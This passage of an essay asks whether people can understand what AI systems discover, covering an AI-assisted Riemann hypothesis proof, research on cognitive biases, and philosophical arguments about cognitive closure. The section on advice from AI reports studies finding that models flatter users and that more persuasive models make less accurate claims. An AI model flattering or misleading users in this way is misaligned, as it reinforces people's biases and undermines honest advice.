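Naskręcki locates the difficulty in the first step, proving the ceiling. This step uses "theta lifts", which turn one highly symmetrical function into another. For primes up to x, the proof chains together about √x theta lifts, so primes up to a million would need a chain of about a thousand. He describes the other two steps as well understood.

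The most detailed attempt to explain the ceiling in ordinary mathematics is Michael Rubinstein's 265-page guide, which he wrote with the help of three AI systems and posted on 22 November. He works through the simplest case in full, but for the general case he reduces the ceiling to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright. The Lean proof leaves no doubt that the ceiling holds, so only the explanation is incomplete.

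Shorter accounts soon followed. By the end of November there was a 45-page outline of Sernau's version, also from Rubinstein, and a 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University, who had Claude draft it and listed the steps it still assumes without proof. On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear a talk by the number theorist Jack Thorne, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. This was progress, since no readable account of any length had existed on 20 November. But it was less progress than the falling page counts suggest, because the shorter documents leave out much of what the longer ones contain.

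This bears on the earlier question of whether machines will find results that can't be split into parts small enough for people to understand. The Riemann proof can be split, at least at the top level. We don't yet know whether the ceiling can be too, or whether someone will have to accept a thousand-step argument just because each step checks out.

The proof's ingredients also seem to be familiar. Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that it has needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell. This is a first impression, since Zador is a neuroscientist and generated his map of the proof automatically. Many people had expected a proof to need a deep new insight, and the leading mathematician Terence Tao had said in March that it would probably take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. If Zador's impression holds up, specialists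 already have most of the chunks they need, but different specialists have different ones. To have them all, one person would need to learn several fields, each of which can take years.

### Where the proof is stuck

*Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026) divides solving a problem into five stages. Before AI separated these stages, mathematicians treated the first as the whole job, because someone who found a proof generally had to understand it, and the other stages tended to follow.

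| Stage | The Riemann proof in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Generation: finding a proof | Took about six weeks |
| Verification: making sure it is correct | Took about a day after release |
| Exposition: explaining it clearly | Partial guides, mostly drafted with AI |
| Acceptance: other mathematicians digest it and use it in their own work | Mathematicians accept the theorem, but few can use the method |
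| Absorption: it becomes part of the standard theory | Hardly begun |

The six weeks run from 6 October to 16 November, according to the timeline Mowshowitz (2026) summarises in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The later stages will be much slower. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects it to take years to distil the ideas.

The bottleneck has therefore moved from finding proofs to digesting them. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, written on the day of the Riemann announcement, Tao (2026) ranked three new AI-assisted results by how far people had digested them. The first, on the equations of a frictionless fluid, had a proof that people could read. The second, on Navier–Stokes, had a clear strategy but needed a proper write-up. The Riemann proof was the least digested,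 though Tao thought it would help that mathematicians could ask Alpöge questions.

Smaller results can spread faster. In *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*, Lamzouri offered a talk to general mathematicians in Bonn only three weeks after an announcement about these zeros that involved an internal version of Claude.

AI can help with exposition, but Tao finds that it often dwells on trivial steps and hurries past the interesting ones. He also worries about prose that is too smooth. A human author who struggled with a step tends to leave signs of it, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, which show the reader where to slow down. As a young man, Tao filled the margins of a paper by the mathematician Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes, and he came to understand how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers.

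A clear explanation can also describe the wrong argument. OpenAI's September result came with a written proof and a Lean proof, and Torres reports a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the two didn't correspond. Someone who studied the written proof and trusted it because of the Lean check would have been relying on a check of a different proof. Rubinstein and Adriazola partly avoid this risk in their guides by stating which parts they take from the Lean code.

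Acceptance and absorption are harder to speed up, because they consist of people learning the mathematics. OpenAI released 377 results in October, most of them from a single prompt each, according to Torres. If an expert needed a month to digest each result, the whole set would take more than 31 years of expert time, and more results are coming. Tao calls the problem "proof indigestion". He notes that a website of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős already holds dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of which no expert has yet volunteered to vouch for.

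Part of the shortage comes from incentives, which people can change. Mathematicians have traditionally won jobs and prizes by proving things first. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) proposes giving similar credit for a "motivated explanation" that makes a known result easier to understand. More people would then spend their time on digestion, though no one would learn any faster.

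Tao goes further and says that a proof nobody can explain should count as incomplete, even if a computer has checked it. That is a sensible rule for deciding what to publish. However, "checked but not understood" describes such a proof more accurately, because explaining it won't make the theorem any more certain.

### Crumbs from the table

In a story published in *Nature*, Ted Chiang (2000) imagined a world in which people fail to absorb what more capable minds discover. The story takes the form of an editorial in a scientific journal that has received no original research for 25 years. "Metahumans" do all the new science and share it through direct links between their brains, which ordinary people can't use. Human scientists have become interpreters who puzzle over translated papers, take metahuman devices apart to see how they work, and monitor metahuman laboratories from a distance.

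Nobody in the story can become a metahuman as an adult, because the necessary gene therapy only works before an embryo's brain begins to form. Parents who choose it must either watch their child become incomprehensible to them or cut the child off from other metahumans, and almost all parents now refuse it. According to the editorial, human research is still worth continuing because people might discover a way to upgrade an adult mind gradually. Metahumans have no need of such a method and may not even think of it.

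This kind of work is familiar to some scientists. In 4 gravitons' *Science as Hermeneutics*, a physicist who studies particle collisions explains that the standard method of calculation already contains every pattern in the results, but in a form that people can't use. Physicists do the long calculation, look for a pattern in the answer and then try to explain why it holds. The Go professionals did much the same with corner invasions.

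Carter, in *The Legibility Problem*, thinks that real science could still end up like the science in Chiang's story. The title refers to the risk that knowledge produced by AI becomes incompatible with human understanding. Today's top chess players are stronger than any earlier generation because they study with engines, yet the engines still make moves that nobody can fully explain. Machines that did science together might develop their own concepts and stop using human language among themselves. Their discoveries could then go unused, because a hospital or a regulator can't act on something that nobody can interpret.

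Carter accepts that legibility is a matter of degree. Doctors have prescribed the diabetes drug metformin for decades without fully understanding how it works. But people found metformin through a long series of experiments they did understand, whereas a drug designed by machines might have no such history.

The opposing case is that abstraction can make machine discoveries learnable for people. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* points out that universities routinely teach quantum mechanics and general relativity to undergraduates, whose brains are much like those of our cave-dwelling ancestors. Good concepts compress a great deal of work into something a student can learn, and the post predicts that AI will compress its own findings in the same way. It concedes that people may not follow every step, just as nobody now checks by hand that a computer has multiplied two large numbers correctly.

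So far, the evidence fits this view better than it fits Chiang's story, in which translations of the latest findings baffle even the most brilliant people. The Riemann proof, by contrast, became more than 200 times shorter in five days, and within two weeks it had a map, several guides and a crowded lecture. Machines did much of this work. Chiang's metahumans had little interest in explaining themselves, whereas people can ask a language model to explain anything as often as they like.

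But these are fairly easy cases. Language models learned their mathematics from human writing, so it isn't surprising that the Riemann proof uses concepts people recognise. AlphaZero learned chess without human games, which makes it a better test of unfamiliar ideas, but Schut and colleagues discarded the ideas that were hardest to teach. Relativity is an imperfect precedent because a human thought of it and others had decades to simplify it. Logicians have shown that some theorems have no short proof, so compression can't always work.

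People will probably be able to understand most of the individual results they care enough about, but the share of all results that anyone understands will probably keep shrinking. Carter's worry would have stronger support if an important proof got no shorter or clearer after twenty years of work by good mathematicians with good models. Even then, it would be hard to tell a proof that no human could understand from one that people could understand once someone had the right idea.

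## Which biases would better brains or better tools remove?

The sceptic's argument relies on biased judgement as well as small working memory. But biases have different causes, so a remedy for one may not help with another. People may be biased because they never learned the right method, because evolution made them oversensitive to a danger, because they have too little time to think, or because they want a particular answer. A faster brain would let people do more thinking in the time they have, but it wouldn't stop them wanting a particular answer.

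### Not knowing the method

Suppose a school runs 1,000 essays through a program that detects copying. The program flags 90% of copied essays, but also 5% of honest ones. It flags an essay by a girl called Maya, and the head teacher concludes that she is at least 90% likely to have copied. He has neglected the base rate, which is the share of pupils who copy in the first place. If that is 2%, the program will give these results:

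| | Essays | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Copied | 20 | 18 |
| Honest | 980 | 49 |

Only 18 of the 67 flagged essays are copied, so the chance that Maya copied is about 27%.

The head teacher can do this arithmetic, but he doesn't know that he needs it. In 1995 the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage found that people solved about 16% of such problems when given percentages and 46% when given counts, like those in the table. Counts, like place-value numerals, help by making the necessary steps easy to see.

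This kind of bias is the easiest to remove. A lesson in statistics can remove it, and so can a chatbot if the head teacher thinks to ask. Extra working memory would make the calculation easier but wouldn't help him realise that he needs to do it.

### Unequal costs of error

Other biases may exist because they once kept people alive. *The Paranoid Optimist* (Haselton and Nettle, 2006) sets out error management theory, which holds that when evidence is uncertain and one kind of mistake has regularly done more harm than the other, natural selection should favour a bias towards the less harmful mistake.

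In their main example, an animal sees something in the grass that could be a snake or a stick. Jumping away from a stick wastes 1 unit of energy, while failing to jump away from a snake costs up to 50. If p is the chance that it is a snake, jumping is worthwhile when:

50 × p > 1 × (1 − p)

An animal that always jumps away from what might be a snake does better than one that never jumps whenever p, the chance that it is a snake, is more than about 2%. Suppose p is 3%. Over 100 encounters, the animal that always jumps wastes 97 units on sticks, while the one that never jumps loses 150 units to three snakes. The first animal is wrong 97% of the time but still better off. For the same reason, smoke detectors are made sensitive enough to go off when someone burns toast.

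These sensitivities evolved in a world without cars or electricity. In experiments that Haselton and Nettle describe, people saw pictures and received electric shocks. They overestimated how often the shocks went with snakes and spiders, but not how often they went with damaged electrical sockets, even though only the sockets are likely to shock anyone in real life.

The theory also predicts that people will be optimistic when trying risks little and success is valuable. Because it can explain both fear and optimism, it might seem to fit almost any result, so its best support comes from biases that researchers predicted in advance. For example, people tend to underestimate how fully their partners have forgiven them, and an unnecessary apology does much less harm than an unresolved quarrel.

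McKay and Efferson point out that biased behaviour doesn't require biased belief. A walker can think "that's almost certainly a stick" and jump anyway. False beliefs are useful only if the mind has trouble forming accurate ones, so a person with better judgement could give them up and stay just as cautious.

More speed or memory would probably not remove a fear of snakes, because the fear doesn't come from a shortage of either. The fear response would have to become less sensitive. Treatment can do this, but Haselton and Nettle report that the fear easily returns. Tools can work around the problem by giving people better information. A driver can learn from accident statistics that the car is more dangerous than the snake, but may still flinch only at the snake.

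### Stopping too soon

In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and asked them what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median guess was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. Psychologists call this anchoring. People start from a number they have in mind and don't move far enough from it.

Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017), in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, argue that stopping early can be sensible. They call a mind resource-rational if it makes the best use of limited time and computation, even when its answers are then predictably biased. In their model, a person estimates a number like this:

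1. Start from the anchor.
2. Consider a small change. Accept it if the new number seems more plausible, and occasionally even if it doesn't.
3. Repeat until another step would cost more in time than it would gain in accuracy.

The average error shrinks by roughly the same proportion at each step, so each step achieves less than the one before. If D is the distance from the anchor to the right answer, r is the share of the error that survives each step and c is the cost of a step, then after t steps:

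total cost = D × rᵗ + c × t

Lieder and colleagues mention people who estimate the boiling point of water on Mount Everest by starting from 100°C and working down. The answer is about 70°C, so D is 30. Suppose each step removes a fifth of the remaining error, each degree of error carries a penalty of 1 unit, and each step carries a penalty of 2. The first step removes 6 degrees and is well worth taking. The sixth would remove just under 2, so the person stops after five and answers "about 80". The table shows what happens if the same person thinks faster, which lowers the penalty for each step.

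| Speed of thought | Cost of a step | Steps taken | Error left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 | 5 | 9.8°C |
| 10 times faster | 0.2 | 16 | 0.8°C |
| 100 times faster | 0.02 | 26 | 0.09°C |

Thinking ten times faster removes most of the bias, but some always remains, because at some point the next step isn't worth even the little time it takes. A faster mind would probably also take on harder questions that need more steps, and the bias would grow again. Speed also can't make up for ignorance. The steps lead towards whatever the person's knowledge makes most plausible, so someone who thinks water boils at a higher temperature on a mountain will confidently move their answer in the wrong direction.

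Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, tested the model by asking people to predict when a passenger would board a bus. The researchers estimated each person's starting guess, or anchor, and measured how far the predictions moved from it towards the right answer. Participants moved 58% of the way when only mistakes lost them points, and 20% when only time did. In a second experiment, the researchers supplied the anchors, and people again adjusted more when errors were penalized and less when time was.

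This is good evidence that people adjust their effort to the stakes, though the first experiment analysed only 24 participants. It is weaker evidence that they stop at the best point, since participants with free time still fell 42% short. Part of that gap was unavoidable because the buses' delays were partly random. Each prediction was also worth at most one cent, so participants may have valued their time more than the experimenters did.

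### Wanting a particular answer

In 2008 the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West told some Americans that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill people in the other vehicle in a crash. About 78% thought the United States should ban it. Others heard the same about an American car, the Ford Explorer, and 51% thought Germany should ban it. Psychologists call this myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence in favour of one's own opinions or group. Participants who scored above average for intelligence showed as much of this bias as the rest.

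Greater ability might even worsen this bias by making people better at finding reasons for what they already believe. The psychologist Dan Kahan and colleagues called this idea motivated numeracy and tested it with data on skin cream and gun control. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives an invented example of the kind of problem they used.

| | Crime rose | Crime fell |
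|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 |

Kahan and colleagues reported in 2017 that political opponents disagreed most about data on gun control when they were highly numerate. In one example, crime rose in 223 cities with gun control, or 75% of them, and in 107 cities without it, or 84%. The percentages favour gun control, but someone who compares only the counts will conclude that it increases crime. Opponents of gun control may be happy with that conclusion, while supporters have a reason to check it, but only people who are good with numbers will find the mistake.

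Later studies have mostly failed to confirm this. In *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning* (2019), Connor, Sullivan and colleagues gave 746 western Europeans similar problems about immigration. Participants' politics affected their answers, but the highly numerate were no more polarised than the others. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists several more studies that didn't find the effect.

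In emails reproduced in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), Kahan objected that one early failed replication differed from his study in its sample size and in how widely its participants varied in numeracy and ideology. That objection is reasonable for a small study, but it is hard to make against *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023), which used a large, nationally representative sample of Americans and five contentious issues. Participants were more accurate when the data suited their politics, but numerate participants were more accurate than others whichever side the data favoured.

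Greater ability doesn't seem to make partisanship worse, at least when people read a table, but it doesn't remove it either. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* found that more numerate people were less biased overall, but they favoured conclusions that fit their attitudes to climate change just as strongly as less numerate people did.

### Are cleverer people less biased?

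For other biases, the answer depends partly on how researchers test them. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* reports that anchoring, base-rate neglect and several other classic biases are largely unrelated to intelligence among university students when each participant sees only one version of a problem. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, also gave each person one version, but tested 404 adults from the general public. People who scored higher on a reasoning test were less prone to anchoring, to judging a decision by its outcome and to accepting a bad argument because they believed its conclusion. They were not clearly less prone to self-serving bias or to letting one good quality influence their whole view of a person.

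Ability seems to help most when people know what to guard against. For example, if all things that are smoked are good for the health, and cigarettes are smoked, it follows that cigarettes are good for the health, although that conclusion is false. When experimenters tell people to judge only whether a conclusion follows, more intelligent people are better at setting aside what they know. But Stanovich and West did not tell their participants to ignore which country made the car, and voters and scientists rarely get such a reminder either.

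People also tend to think that bias is a problem for others. In 2012 West, Russell Meserve and Stanovich found that this "bias blind spot" was larger in people with greater cognitive ability, although these people generally did no better on tests of the biases themselves. Mandel and colleagues found the same link in two experiments, but it was weak. The correlation was 0.20, so ability accounted for about 4% of the variation in the size of people's blind spots.

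They also suspect that the questions create much of the blind spot. Researchers typically tell participants that people in general show a certain bias, then ask how much the average person shows it. Participants who say "quite a lot" may just believe what they have read, which implies nothing definite about themselves. The blind spot is therefore doubtful evidence that clever people lack self-knowledge, but it also gives no reason to expect that an augmented person would notice more of their own biases.

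### Training people to notice

If people often fail because they don't notice when to be careful, training might help more than extra ability. In 2015, Carey Morewedge and colleagues tested a single training session in which people either played a computer game or watched a video about particular biases. The game gave players practice and personal feedback. It reduced the biases by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% two months or more later. The video reduced them by at least 19% both times.

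These were laboratory tests, and participants may have realised what the researchers were looking for. Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge tried to avoid this in 2019. They trained 290 graduate students to resist confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports one's first idea. The students' course also included a case study in which they had to decide whether to enter a car race. It was based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. Some students happened to do the training before the case and others after it, and nobody mentioned any connection between the two. Those who had already trained were 29% less likely to choose the worse option, which confirmed the obvious first idea.

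This gain of about a quarter, lasting two months, is better than anything working-memory training has achieved on tasks unlike those people practised, probably because the students had learned a method they could use elsewhere, such as asking what evidence would prove them wrong. But the study used only one case, and the timetable, rather than random assignment, determined who trained first. Many students still chose the worse option after training. The gain is useful, but people may need regular refreshers to keep it.

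### Advice from AI

Besides supplying a missing method, an AI model can argue with someone for as long as they like. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with a model that answered their evidence point by point. Their confidence in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. This is striking because people often hold such beliefs for reasons of identity, which are often thought to make them resistant to facts.

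But a model that can talk people out of a false belief can presumably also talk them into one. In experiments with nearly 77,000 people, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that the methods that made models more persuasive about politics also tended to make the models' claims less accurate.

Models have biases too. In 2025 Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared people's answers to moral dilemmas with those of several models. The models' answers favoured doing nothing even more strongly than people's did. Most models also tended to answer "no", so their advice could change with the wording. Such a model might answer "no" both when someone asks whether to report a colleague and when she asks whether to keep quiet. The researchers traced these biases mainly to the training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

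Flattery from AI models is a more serious problem because it strengthens the bias that ability reduces least. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In their experiments, participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated the flattering model more highly and trusted it more. Developers can train models to flatter less, and newer models may already flatter less, but users' preference for flattery gives companies a reason to keep it.

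Users can avoid some of this flattery by hiding which side they are on. Someone who writes "My neighbour and I disagree about this fence; here are both accounts" gives a model less to flatter than someone who begins "My impossible neighbour...". But myside bias tends to prevent the self-awareness this takes, so hiding the user's side would work better as a default setting than as advice.

### Good rules for an uncertain world

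Gigerenzer thinks psychologists are too quick to call people irrational. Haselton and Buss (2003), in *Biases in Social Judgment*, summarise two such objections: some biases come from badly designed experiments, and others are departures from a standard that doesn't suit the problem. Anchoring may partly be an example, because in ordinary conversation someone who asks "Is it more than 500 miles?" has usually chosen the number for a reason, so it makes sense to take it as a hint.

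His most interesting claim is that ignoring information can improve a decision. An investor choosing among 25 funds could estimate how each will perform and how they will move together, then calculate the best mixture. Or she could put an equal amount in each. In 2009 Victor DeMiguel and colleagues tested 14 sophisticated methods on real data, and none consistently beat equal shares. They calculated that the standard method would need about 3,000 months of data to do so. With only a few decades of prices, its estimates are too distorted by chance variation.

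A faster brain would give an investor no reason to stop dividing her money equally, even though the strategy looks lazy. She would need 250 years of data to justify a different split, and a machine with the same records would lack that data too. Gigerenzer's argument therefore shows that some apparent biases are not part of the gap between people and machines.

The argument from uncertainty doesn't excuse every bias. The head teacher had every figure he needed and still got Maya's chances badly wrong, and uncertainty doesn't explain why people think the same crash statistics justify banning a German car but not an American one. Simple rules also fail when conditions change, so a person has to know when to stop trusting them. The argument is weakest in mathematics, where a proof follows known rules and a shortcut that usually works isn't good enough.

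### Bias and understanding

Most of this research measures judgement, meaning whether people reach the right verdict or choose the right action, which is different from understanding. A supporter and an opponent of gun control can both explain why 75% and 84% are the numbers to compare, even if only one of them likes the result. Similarly, a historian can explain why medieval doctors bled their patients without endorsing the practice.

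People can also understand something that their biases still contradict. When they watch a film of moving circles and squares, they find it hard not to see the shapes chasing and fleeing each other. Haselton and Nettle connect this with error management, since it was safer to suspect a living creature where there was none than to overlook a real one. The impression persists even though viewers know that circles don't want anything. Physicists likewise learned to explain the planets without attributing intentions to them.

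Bias can do particular harm when it stops people from looking for an explanation. Someone who dismisses a strange idea never learns it, and someone who overestimates their understanding sees no reason to keep studying. Go professionals, for example, had little reason to rethink early corner invasions until programs began winning with them. Those wins gave the players evidence that was hard to explain away, without any change to their brains.

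Bias seems to delay understanding more than it limits it, at least where people can test their ideas. A biased mathematician may spend years on a hopeless approach, but the proof checker Lean will reject a false step even if the author is attached to it. Colleagues with different biases catch other mistakes. In politics or ethics, where tests are rarer and people care more about the answer, a bias might prevent understanding for a lifetime.

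Working memory limits differ from biases because a person can't overcome them just by learning that they exist. So if some discoveries stay beyond human understanding, biased judgement is unlikely to be the main reason, although it may well determine how long people take to reach the others.

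## Are there things no human could understand, however augmented?

A dog will never learn what a prime number is. More memory or better judgement wouldn't help, because a dog can't form the idea of dividing one number by another. Some philosophers believe that people also can't form the concepts needed to grasp some truths, a limitation they call cognitive closure. If they are right, some of what machines discover could stay beyond human understanding even if people overcame their biases and their small working memory.

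### The case for closure

In 1975 the linguist Noam Chomsky divided open questions into "problems", which human minds are equipped to solve, and "mysteries", which will always elude them. In 1983 the philosopher Jerry Fodor gave a general reason to expect mysteries. As Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) explain in *The end of science?*, Fodor thought that any finite mind has a built-in structure that restricts what it can represent, so there must be thoughts that people are "unequipped to think". He dismissed the idea of a mind without such limits as incoherent. His argument applies to machines too, so an AI would have its own blind spots, though not necessarily the same as ours.

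The philosopher Colin McGinn applied the idea to consciousness in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989). He imagines a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it has seen, heard or felt. It might watch a puddle dry up and wonder where the water had gone, but it could never think of molecules, which are too small to see. The physical world would always baffle such a mind, even though nothing about the puddle is inherently mysterious.

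McGinn thinks people are equally stuck on how the brain produces consciousness. He accepts that some natural property of the brain explains it, but he thinks looking inward won't reveal that property, because someone who concentrates on a toothache notices the pain, not how it depends on neurons. He argues that examining the brain won't reveal it either, because the senses only show us things arranged in space. He adds that a full theory would have to tell us what it is like for a bat to find its way by echoes, which nobody can grasp without having had such experiences. In *Too hard for our kind of mind*, published in the London Review of Books, Fodor summed up McGinn's view by suggesting that we may be "smart in the wrong way" for the problem rather than too stupid for it.

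The general case for closure goes like this.

1. Every mind has a built-in structure that limits which concepts it can form.
2. These limits put some truths out of reach of other animals, as they put arithmetic out of reach of dogs.
3. The human mind is limited in the same way, though less severely.
4. Therefore some truths are out of reach of people.

The weakest premise is that human minds are limited in the same way as other animals' minds. Boudry and colleagues compare an adding machine with a computer. Both have a fixed structure, but the adding machine can only add, while the computer can run any program that fits in its memory. Human thought may likewise have become open-ended when people acquired language and, later, writing and mathematics. Dogs have nothing similar, so their failure with prime numbers is weak evidence of where people will fail.

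Defenders of closure often argue that our ancestors didn't need to understand the universe to survive, so natural selection would not have favored brains that could. But this argument would have led to false predictions. Boudry and colleagues imagine alien scientists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago and found people adapted to medium-sized objects moving at low speeds. The aliens might well have concluded that people would never understand curved space-time, which physics students now learn about with much the same brains.

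McGinn compares us to five-year-olds trying to understand relativity, but some five-year-olds grow up to understand it. Past successes show that being baffled by a problem, even for a very long time, is poor evidence that humans can never understand it, though they don't prove that people can understand everything.

### What nobody can picture

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, object that McGinn confuses being unable to find the true theory of something with finding it but being unable to grasp it intuitively. McGinn concludes that the theory of consciousness is out of reach, but most of his evidence concerns how bewildering the subject feels.

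Boudry and colleagues give the example of a tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. Probably nobody can picture one, but its corners and edges are easy to count. If we slide a square at right angles to itself, it sweeps out a cube. If we could slide a cube in a fourth direction, it would sweep out a tesseract. The cube has 8 corners at the start of the slide and 8 at the end, so the tesseract has 16. The cube also has 12 edges at the start and 12 at the end, and each of its 8 corners traces another edge as it moves, so the tesseract has 32 edges.

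Someone who follows this can say why the answer is 32. They can also answer a what-if question, such as how many edges the five-dimensional version has (32 + 32 + 16 = 80). By any reasonable test they understand this fact about tesseracts, although they can't picture one. So being unable to picture something doesn't necessarily prevent people from understanding it.

Quantum mechanics is a harder case. Physicists use it to make extremely accurate predictions, yet Richard Feynman, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on it, said that nobody understands it. Vlerick and Boudry think it may be an example of a true theory that people can't intuitively grasp. They regard the missing feeling of understanding as irrelevant to whether people know how the world works. They are right about the feeling, but understanding also takes more than accurate predictions, because someone can make those by following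 a recipe.

Boudry and colleagues give a better reason for optimism. Physicists do develop a feel for the subject. A beginner has to trust the mathematics and work through every line, but an expert often knows roughly what the answer should be before calculating it, and notices when a result looks wrong. Comparisons with familiar things help. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which limits how exactly a particle can have both a position and a momentum, follows from a property of all waves, including sound. A sound has to last a while to have a definite pitch, so a long violin note has one and a click, which happens at a definite moment, does not. Students who know this about sound have a reason to expect the principle, and once they are used to it they can use it to make sense of something else.

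Boudry and colleagues therefore expect that, if human understanding has limits, progress near them would take more and more effort but never become impossible. They also think McGinn's pessimism is less modest than it sounds, because he would already have to know a good deal about consciousness to know that no combination of notation, instruments and colleagues will ever explain it.

Vlerick and Boudry acknowledge that they haven't shown that people can understand everything, only that McGinn's argument fails.

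### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch goes much further. In a 2011 book, which *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes at length, he argues that people can explain anything that can be explained. The astrophysicist Martin Rees had suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if our brains are only too slow or too small, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If the limit is of some other kind, part of the world has no explanation we could ever reach, and he considers that claim no better than belief in the supernatural.

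The second half of the dilemma fails because something can be beyond a creature's understanding without being supernatural. A dog can't understand thunder, but thunder is still natural. McGinn likewise insists that consciousness has a natural explanation that humans can't understand. Deutsch could answer that people can understand anything that can be explained, but that assumes what he set out to prove.

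The claim about speed and memory has stronger support. With enough paper and time, a person can work through any program a computer can run. Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, concludes that human brains can think anything an artificial general intelligence could, barring differences in speed and memory, which he expects technology to remove.

To estimate the difference in speed, suppose a woman wants to follow a small neural network by hand as it identifies a handwritten digit. The network takes in 784 numbers, one for the brightness of each dot in a 28-by-28 picture. It combines them in 100 artificial neurons, then combines those results in ten more, one for each possible digit. This takes 79,400 multiplications (784 × 100 + 100 × 10), with an addition after each.

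The table assumes she needs 30 seconds for each multiplication and addition, works 2,000 hours a year and never makes a mistake. The other rows are for a language model with a billion weights (the adjustable numbers in a network), which is small by current standards. They assume the model uses each weight once per token.

| Task | Multiplications | Time by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Identify one digit | 79,400 | 662 hours, or about 4 working months |
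| Produce one token | 1 billion | 8.3 million hours, or about 4,200 working years |
| Produce a paragraph of 100 tokens | 100 billion | 833 million hours, or about 420,000 working years |

Deutsch would sensibly tell her to use a computer. But even if she did all four months of arithmetic herself and arrived at 7, she might still have no idea why the network's answer was 7 instead of 1.

### Searle's room

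The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook. People outside post questions in Chinese through a slot. The man looks up the shapes in the rulebook, copies out the shapes it prescribes and posts them back. The answers are so good that the people outside believe they are talking to a Chinese speaker, but the man understands neither the questions nor the answers.

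Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, so a computer doesn't understand Chinese either. Many critics reply that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole room, including its rulebook and notes, does understand. That dispute is still open, but Searle and these critics agree that the man doesn't understand Chinese, which is enough to show that a person can carry out a computation without understanding what it is about.

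Searle also thought that the man still wouldn't understand Chinese if he memorised the whole rulebook and did all the work in his head. Some critics would say that his brain was now also running a second mind, which did understand it. On either view, the man couldn't tell anyone what the questions were about. An implant that gave its user enough speed and memory to run an AI's program internally might leave the user in the same position.

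*David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* gives a more familiar example. One contributor could probably have learned in kindergarten to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic, which describes how computer circuits work, but would have had no idea what the symbols were for and couldn't have worked out a forgotten rule again.

According to The Deep Dish's *Book review*, the second part of Deutsch's argument is that people can create new explanations. He doesn't equate computing with understanding. A handheld games console can in principle run any program, but it doesn't come up with theories. Deutsch believes the ability to create explanations is all or nothing, so anyone who has it at all can eventually explain anything.

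His case therefore depends on the second part, which has much weaker support. Mathematicians have proved that a few simple operations can carry out any computation a standard computer can do, but nobody has proved anything similar about explanations. A mind might create new explanations endlessly and still never reach some of them, just as someone could list even numbers forever without reaching 7. Deutsch only "tentatively" assumes that the various abilities involved go together.

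An interviewer on the Dwarkesh Podcast raised a practical objection with Deutsch. In an American literacy survey, more than a fifth of adults scored in the lowest group, whose members can't do tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip, and the interviewer asked whether they could explain quantum computing. Deutsch answered that some people with brain damage would need better hardware as well as new knowledge. He thereby conceded that a human brain can fall short of universality, but the survey is weak evidence that many do, because some of those adults may never have had a chance to learn or may have struggled with English.

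Deutsch has a stronger case if we consider how the man in the room might come to understand Chinese. He would take lessons from a good teacher, who would start with a few words and point at things, rather than follow the rulebook faster. Similarly, the woman with the neural network might look for what its 100 neurons respond to and find that one detects the horizontal bar at the top of a 7. Whether people can understand what an AI understands depends on whether such lessons exist, and being able to do the arithmetic doesn't show that they do.

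### Explanations that are too long to follow

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that an advanced AI couldn't explain some of its decisions in a way that was both completely accurate and comprehensible to people.

His example is a network that approves or refuses mortgages after weighing a hundred facts about each applicant. A complete explanation would list every fact and every weight, which would amount to a copy of the network. A short explanation might mention the two most important facts, but the other 98 also contributed, and the decision might have been different without them.

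Yampolskiy supports this with a theorem about compression. There are eight strings of three binary digits but only six shorter ones (0, 1, 00, 01, 10 and 11), so no code can give every three-digit string its own shorter string. The same is true at any length, so some data can't be shortened without losing information. If an AI's decision depended on data like that, any shorter explanation would have to leave something out.

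But an explanation can leave things out and still be accurate. The lender could tell a refused applicant, "If your debts had been £3,000 lower and nothing else had changed, we would have approved the loan." Anyone with access to the network could confirm this by running it again with the lower figure. The explanation is true and easy to understand, though it answers only one what-if question. Yampolskiy's argument rules out a short explanation that answers all of them, but hardly anyone understands anything that well, including the reasons for their own choices.

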